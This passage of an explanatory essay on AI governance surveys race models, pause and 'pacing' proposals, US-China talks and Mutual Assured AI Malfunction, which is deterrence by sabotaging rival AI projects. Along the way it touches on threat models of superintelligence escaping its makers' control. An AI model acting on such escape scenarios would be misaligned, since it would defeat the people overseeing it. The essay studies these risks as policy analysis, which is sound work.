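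Above 3.6%, a developer that trusts the other to hold back does best by holding back too. But if it expects the other to build, it will build too, because the risk is the same either way and building gives it a chance to win. Restraint and racing are therefore both stable, and the developers will hold back only if each trusts the other to do the same.

The amount of trust they need depends on the risk and on how much they fear losing. The table shows how confident a developer must be that the other will hold back before it should do the same:

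| Risk of catastrophe | If being beaten is worth 0 | If being beaten is as bad as a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 97% |
| 10% | 39% | 88% |
| 20% | 18% | 71% |

The payoffs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more elaborate model by Fudenberg and Koh with a similar result, in which two firms can race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high. It also notes that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to slow down together.

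Whether developers keep an agreement to stop depends on how large each believes the risk is. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 1%, the second will break the agreement whenever it can get away with it. Experts disagree by at least that much. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything.

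Extra players also make trust harder. If six companies are each 90% likely to keep an agreement, and they decide independently, the chance that all six keep it is only 53%.

### Racing to the precipice

The game so far treats the risk as fixed, but developers can reduce it by taking precautions, and competition gives them a reason not to. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this effect:

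1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. Precautions therefore cost a team part of its lead.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

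Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety level slightly, by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

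If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. A higher *μ* makes the race safer because skill matters more and skimping on safety helps a team less.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

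| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 at maximum enmity and 0.6 at half that enmity.

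More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But extra teams make it safer when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

The finding about knowledge poses a problem for a treaty, which depends on sharing information. But the teams in the model can't agree to stop, so the finding shows only how information affects a race already under way. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

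In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Their choices also depended on whether their opponent had just played safely. Governments may not behave like volunteers in a game, but if they did, both tendencies would make a real race harder to de-escalate.

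If racing raises the risk enough, a developer should hold back even when its rival builds, because the danger from joining the race outweighs the chance of winning it. In the first game, suppose a single builder carries a 10% risk. If a race between two builders raises the risk above about 14%, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this situation "Safe Harmony". Their model adds a difference in strength between two countries, which can lead to a less stable result. A confident leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe, while the weaker country sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. They also find that countries are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. They judge that the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing as people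 take the risk more seriously. (Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.)

### Do the reasons for racing count against it?

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed enough to know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they imply racing is extremely dangerous.

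If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project's data centres before the work was finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but that contradicts the second assumption. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible on the necessary scale. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States might lose.

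A machine that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman think it would give its owner a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for other countries to respond. That speed would also leave its makers very little time to learn to control it. Even a machine that stayed under control could let the few people in charge of it overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

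They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, like the game above when the risk is over 3.6%. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. If one country breaks the agreement alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that the other will. Verification could therefore be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

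Their argument is strong against anyone who wants to race for military supremacy, but its conclusion holds only if restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely. They give an example in which it doesn't. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it should build one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, the American project would itself have raised the chance of a Chinese one, which would change the comparison.

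The argument also gives little reason to stop to a company that only wants to sell better products. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Arms control works best under these conditions. As of late 2026, their expectation looks doubtful because companies are approaching superintelligence by improving the general models they sell to offices and programmers. They could therefore reach it through ordinary competition, without any government choosing to race.

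### What would stopping alone buy?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Stopping alone therefore allows some time for safety research, but probably not enough to solve the control problem if it is as hard as Scher and colleagues think.

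If the leading country stopped, a rival might take longer to catch up than the number of months it is behind. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of China's real position.

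In the same model, a joint pause could weaken with time because compute keeps growing, so a country that secretly restarted its research could advance faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the beginning of the pause to under six after two years. Each country then has less time to respond to cheating and must pay for closer monitoring. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them.

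Halving the cost of monitoring extends the time an agreement would last to about 32 months, while doubling the cost makes an agreement unworkable from the start. Verified safety research by both countries would extend that time to about 25 months. An agreement breaks down over time only because compute grows, so limits on making chips would probably help it last longer.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that an American pause could be enough in the short term if the United States had a large lead, but that China would otherwise have to join. The think tank IFP recommends extending the American lead to gain time. Export controls can do this by slowing rivals without speeding up American research, whereas developing AI faster would also bring the danger closer.

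### From a pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, in July. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him.

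Campaigners then turned from a short pause to a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 had more than 50,000 signatures when AI Safety Newsletter covered it. In Britain, ControlAI lobbied members of Parliament for a ban. The House of Lords debated superintelligence in January 2026, and Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in September. The government has not supported a ban.

People inside the companies have mostly asked for something weaker than a stop. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier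 Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter asks for a way to slow AI development but doesn't specify when to use it, so someone could sign it and still oppose slowing down today. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the employees explicitly recognised that no laboratory could risk stopping alone. The Center for American Progress notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic began a formal pause afterwards, and suggests that important groups may not engage with the idea until Washington or Beijing treats it as at least possible.

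On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

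This would only slow development. If each of four successive models had to wait 90 days, the total delay would be about a year, and the company could still reach superintelligence afterwards. A ban would prevent that until people had met some condition for safety.

It is hard to tell from the companies' statements alone how sincere they are. A company that would stop if its rivals did has good reason to say so, but so does one that hopes only its rivals will stop. Accepting outside evaluators and a government veto would be better evidence, because both would burden even a company that never meant to cheat.

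### What have governments agreed to?

AI was a main topic when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei then briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. None of this committed any country to slow down.

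Trump's public statements have changed repeatedly:

- On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the *Washington Examiner*.
- In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," provided that they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters.
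- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Trump's tone has varied more than his policy. He has accepted talks and voluntary measures but resisted binding limits. In late September he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

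In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that AI should always remain under human control and that all countries had an equal right to develop it. It also objected to exclusive groups that hold others back. At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control (Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026)).

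Chinese academics have followed the American debate closely. Fudan University has published an account of an Anthropic proposal to pause frontier development and the evidence for it. But this is academic commentary, and neither Xi's remarks nor the 2023 initiative included a call for a pause.

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. At a summit in May 2026, they agreed to start discussions on AI (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid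 AI tensions*, 2026).

The dialogue's name is misleading. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the technology in general. The dialogue is therefore about AI, not necessarily about machines that outperform people at nearly everything.

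Experts disagree about how ambitious these talks should be. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favor modest talks in which technical experts would exchange good practice on shared problems such as cyberattacks, but not negotiate anything like an arms-control treaty.

Scher and colleagues eventually want a treaty, but their plan also starts with small steps. The two countries would first set up secure communication channels, tell each other about large training runs in advance, and exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems. The incident channel could be an early such step. Each exchange would let the countries test each other's honesty before either had given up much.

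### The case against stopping

The most common objection is that a pause would help China. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

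This argument is convincing against stopping alone, but it works against a joint ban only if China would cheat or refuse to sign. Some writers also doubt that an AI lead is worth much. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. The gap between their best models still shrank, partly because more efficient methods let followers catch up cheaply.

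This evidence weakens the case for racing, because a lead that soon disappears is a poor reason to take a serious risk. But it weakens the case for pausing alone too, since the same followers would catch up during the pause. Past leads may not predict future ones if automated research eventually lets one developer pull far ahead.

A second worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. Large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, so rules requiring them could protect large companies from competition. But a compulsory wait between models would mainly slow the leading companies.

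A ban could also protect established companies from competition. Under the draft treaty, they could keep selling models that were already over the training limit, while newcomers could not legally train anything as large. This is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules, though it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

Competition law creates a more immediate obstacle. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, and a promise to delay better models looks a lot like that. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

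Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Antitrust law is a problem for private agreements such as the one the state lawmakers requested. Companies wouldn't need such an agreement if a law required all of them to slow down.

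Many people also distrust the companies' motives. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, and the letter asks the government to act but doesn't require any company to do anything first. Warnings about powerful AI can also advertise a product. Sacks distrusts the companies, so he rejects the rules they propose. Aguirre argues instead that because companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves, every country should require them to get a licence before they develop or release a system.

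### What do the public want?

Polls have found broad support for caution in the United States. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence "should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable". They say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this result. About 60% backed the six-month pause in 2023 polling. In a YouGov poll the same year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

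The wording makes the 64% figure hard to interpret. Few people would want a company to build a machine they had just heard described as not yet safe. People can agree with the statement whether they expect proof of safety next year or only after decades, so agreement doesn't measure support for a long ban. The statement also leaves out the benefits people would have to give up and what China would do.

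Pollsters could learn more by asking separately whether the United States should stop if China agrees to stop under inspection, and whether it should stop even if China carries on. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second.

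## Could superintelligence be prevented without an agreement?

A government that can't persuade its rivals to stop pursuing superintelligence might still be able to force them to. It could try to deter them by threatening to disable any project that came close. Or it could seek dominance by building the most powerful AI itself and using it to prevent anyone else from catching up, as in two of the strategies on Dewey's list.

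### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, described a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Their reasoning runs like this:

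1. A country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Rival countries can't trust it to avoid both outcomes, so they will watch its projects closely.
3. If a project seems close to success, they will disable it.
4. Every country knows this, so none tries.

The responses would escalate, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks. Open strikes on data centres would come later, followed in the worst case by attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder responses gives the other country a chance to back down.

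Hendrycks and his co-authors think that powerful countries will behave roughly like this anyway, and that governments should make the stand-off more stable. Countries could say which projects alarm them, allow mutual inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. If MAIM worked, it would postpone the control problem without anyone having to solve any part of it first.

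### How does it compare with nuclear deterrence?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list the features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM lacks most of them. The main differences are:

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch | Large data centres are easy to see, but the abilities of the models inside are not |
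| A recognisable red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves in many small steps |
| The means to act | Enough weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker | Sabotage may only delay a project |
| A credible threat | A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose | A country at peace must be willing to attack what looks like a civilian business |
| Limited escalation | Fear of total destruction keeps both sides from starting | The deterrer has to start the conflict and then keep it small |

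Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to act before the danger arrives, much as the United States has tried to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A country that uses MAIM therefore doesn't need weapons that could survive a first strike. MAIM also doesn't require anyone to know who sabotaged a project, because the fear of sabotage can discourage a developer whoever is responsible.

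In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr thinks this difference is a serious flaw. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He and two colleagues warned that this could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### What would justify an attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. But a country could approach this line gradually, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol trained Luna, but it is hard to say how many more tasks Sol would have to take over from people before a rival should treat OpenAI's work as a recursion.

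Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But the comparison is weaker for AI, because training a slightly better model is routine and harder to notice than a power grid failure.

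MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to monitor, and a rival would have more time to respond. But the threat would then cover much of today's AI industry, and people would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

Much depends on how much warning governments get. Some critics fear that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. Suppose spies need two months to confirm what is happening, and their government needs two more to decide and act. That leaves plenty of time if the recursion takes a year, but is too slow if it takes three months.

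### Could spies tell what a rival was doing?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a government might miss a real attempt to build superintelligence or attack a harmless project, and that either mistake could be disastrous. For example, American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing ahead.

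False alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose ten out of 1,000 projects are real attempts to build superintelligence, and an intelligence agency flags 90% of these and 5% of the harmless projects. It would flag nine real attempts and about 50 harmless projects, so about 85% of its warnings would be wrong. A careful government would want more evidence before it attacked, but waiting would also seem dangerous if it expected its rival to strike first.

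Better algorithms make the problem worse because satellites can't detect them, and a dangerous project that needed few chips would be harder to find and disable. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. A treaty that limits compute has the same weakness, but inspectors would at least help.

Private companies add to the difficulty. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many of them spread over several sites. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that independent companies also make many of the important decisions about American AI. A Chinese threat would therefore work only if the American government were willing to restrain them, though Delaney expects the government to take a larger role once attacks began.

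According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, laboratories would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that a rival government couldn't watch and disable the work. This balance would be hard to achieve, because terrorists and rival governments could exploit many of the same weaknesses.

### Would sabotage be enough?

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means threatening to make a project fail. It relies less on deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to make a country suffer for trying, even if the project succeeds.

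Suppose a country values sole possession of superintelligence at 100 and mutual restraint at 40. If it tries to build superintelligence and fails, the result is worth 30, because it has wasted a lot of money. It should hold back only if it thinks sabotage has at least an 86% chance of stopping it. If being caught led to a wider war worth −200, a 20% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. Punishment can therefore deter a country even when it is unlikely, but only by making the consequences of a mistake far worse.

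MIRI doubts that denial could be so reliable. Developers watch a training run closely, and if someone corrupts it, they can restore a saved copy. In two war games that included sabotage, the United States and China slowed each other's AI projects but didn't stop them. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres, a fragile supply of chips, and laboratories with weak security. Protecting all of this would take so much time and money that the effort itself would slow a country down. They add that MAIM could help even against a country determined to build superintelligence. The threat might steer it away from the riskiest methods, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

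The danger of escalation is a strong objection to MAIM. The American policy on cyberattacks that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a success for deterrence could also deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Wildeford and Delaney note that a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might risk a nuclear response, and that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination.

Delaney estimated the chances step by step:

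- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25% for the whole sequence. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States doesn't back down. These are one person's judgements, but they show why someone could expect MAIM to slow AI and still not want to rely on it.

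### Would the first country stay ahead?

China has a strong reason to sabotage an American project only if the United States would gain a large and lasting lead. China might instead steal the finished model or catch up a few months later. Even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon in a rival's arsenal, and a few dozen surviving warheads could be enough to deter an attack.

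In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled this question for RAND as a competition between two economies. In the model, better AI is used more widely, which provides experience that improves the AI further. The profits pay for more hardware. The economy that is behind copies the leader and makes its own investments.

Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on which of these effects is larger. In a simplified example, the leader's advantages add 30% to the gap each year. If copying removes 40%, the gap shrinks by 10% a year and halves in less than seven years. If copying removes only 10%, the gap grows by 20% a year and is about two and a half times as large after five years.

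Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of different assumptions and found that early leads sometimes faded and sometimes grew into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion could make a lead permanent, but so could ordinary reinvestment. A follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small, and could usually do little once an intelligence explosion was under way.

This result could encourage a frightened government to attack early, when its evidence is weakest. But the model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under control, and an economic lead doesn't necessarily let a country disarm its rivals. Other work from RAND suggests that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes.

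Leaders' beliefs about the value of a lead may matter as much as its actual value. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about responding to AGI, in which participants who thought that arriving first would bring a major advantage favoured a more aggressive response. That response would have meant bypassing the American government's normal procedures.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he proposes almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would protect its data centres, keep up with AI progress, and prepare society for accidents and attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say their strategy does not aim to slow AI. These plans might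 make war less likely, but they wouldn't prevent superintelligence, so people would still have to control it.

### Building the AI that stops all others

Some Americans would rather win the race and then end it. In the "US National Project" scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the American government develops advanced AI first and uses it to control AI development everywhere. To succeed, it would have to:

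- stay ahead of other countries
- keep its most dangerous AI away from terrorists
- avoid a war
- overcome any technical limits on progress
- keep its own AI under control
- turn its lead in AI into decisive power
- prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home

If each of these seven requirements had an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others, the whole plan would have a 21% chance of success. At 90% each, it would have a 48% chance. One requirement is that the government control its own AI. This is the same problem the project is supposed to protect the world from, and the government would have to solve it during a race.

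The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested in 2012 that a machine could do the policing. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

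The Nanny might be easier to control than an unlimited superintelligence because it would be less capable. But its makers would need to know that its inhibitions worked. It would have to judge correctly what most people would oppose, and stay at its original level of intelligence even when becoming smarter would help it catch offenders. If its makers got any of this wrong, nobody would be strong enough to correct it. The plan therefore requires solving much of the control problem before it can begin. Even a perfect Nanny would only postpone the rest, because somebody would still have to make its successor safe.

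### Preventing dangerous technology everywhere

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. That authority could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government. A singleton could end the race to superintelligence because it would have no rivals. If people ran it, they might not need a superintelligence to keep order.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers when the world might need such strong government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what would happen if someone drew a black ball, a technology that would almost certainly destroy civilisation under present conditions. Nuclear bombs, for instance, might have been a black ball if physics had allowed anyone to make one from common materials. To survive such a technology, the world would need police who could stop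 nearly any individual or small group, and a global authority that could settle the most serious conflicts between countries.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. He offers this as a thought experiment and discusses how badly it could go wrong.

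The surveillance would have to be nearly perfect. If one person in a hundred million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 80 people worldwide. A system with a 99% chance of stopping each of them would still have a 55% chance of missing at least one.

Preventing superintelligence would require mass surveillance only if better algorithms let someone build it on an ordinary computer. The monitoring software could be tool AI, so this approach might avoid the technical control problem. People would instead face the political problem of controlling whoever ran the surveillance system.

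That problem is serious for any form of dominance, because a government that can stop every AI project in the world can probably stop its political opponents too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates four possible futures by their risks, including "lock-in", which means a harmful political order that nobody can change:

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
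| An agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| An American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings come from MIRI, which favours a halt. But the high rating for lock-in under a national project doesn't depend on MIRI's views about alignment. The few officials in charge of the only powerful AI might no longer need the soldiers, taxpayers and foreign allies who limit what governments can do today. An agreed halt gets a medium rating because the people enforcing it could abuse their powers.

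### From threats to an agreement

A proposal called multi-sovereign deterrence tries to divide this power. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities and could halt dangerous work there. Each member country could also halt the work independently, so that nobody could easily turn the organisation into a tyranny. European countries could start the coalition and press the United States and China to join.

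Giving many countries a switch creates the opposite risk. If each of ten members had a 2% chance of ordering a mistaken halt in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. That is tolerable if a halt delays work by a few weeks, but not if it means an air strike. The scheme also requires countries to hand over their compute and accept common rules, so it is already close to a treaty.

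MAIM would also come to look much like a monitored ban if governments tried to make it safer. They would have to explain their red lines, allow inspections and perhaps dismantle some data centres, so that a country that broke the rules would need longer to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until countries can move to a system that is easier to verify. They argue that wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop cheating.

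Under MAIM, countries are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but MIRI objects that the threat isn't credible until they can see what a rival is doing. To get round this, a country might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would bring it closer to war. Delaney recommends research on verification to both supporters and opponents of MAIM, because the research would make any later agreement easier to enforce.

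Deterrence is therefore more useful as a step toward an agreement than as an alternative to one. It could give a reluctant government a reason to negotiate, and the threat of sabotage could discourage cheating afterwards. But it works mainly because each country fears falling behind. If the United States and China stopped fearing each other, their companies could still build an unsafe superintelligence for profit, and only a rule that also covered each country's own projects would prevent that.

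## Have dangerous technologies been given up before?

Many people dismiss a ban on superintelligence because they think somebody will build whatever can be built. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful version of this belief, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease".

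Bostrom reasons that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as scientific instruments and general understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough. His conjecture includes no date, and it would still hold if people obtained a capability and never used it.

He describes two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an exception of the second kind.

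We can't tell from history whether such exceptions exist, because a technology that nobody has built in 50 years might still be built in the 51st. But history is useful for testing the cruder claim that people can't hold back for even a few decades.

### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired (2000) that people should give up some technologies before they exist. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because companies were developing them for profit. He did not think defences would work; for example, a network of tiny machines that hunted down dangerous replicators might itself attack living things. He concluded that the only realistic choice was to give up the most dangerous technologies and some of the knowledge behind them.

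Joy admitted that this would be harder to verify than nuclear arms control. Uranium needs mining and refining, and nuclear tests are easy to detect, but anyone can copy an idea.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to alarm Joy, agreed in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the dangers were real but rejected bans on whole fields. He argued that bans would deprive patients of new treatments and drive research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He also thought that a field like nanotechnology had no clear boundary, since it grew out of efforts in every industry to make things smaller.

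He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. In a letter in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he added that narrow bans would give people more time to develop defences but would not solve the problem.

The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how much to give up. A ban on superintelligence has a narrow aim, so Kurzweil's objection applies mainly to the limits on training and research that would enforce it.

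In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More called relinquishment a utopian fantasy. He pointed out that people had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five countries that had exploded one before 1967. Those five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other members gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

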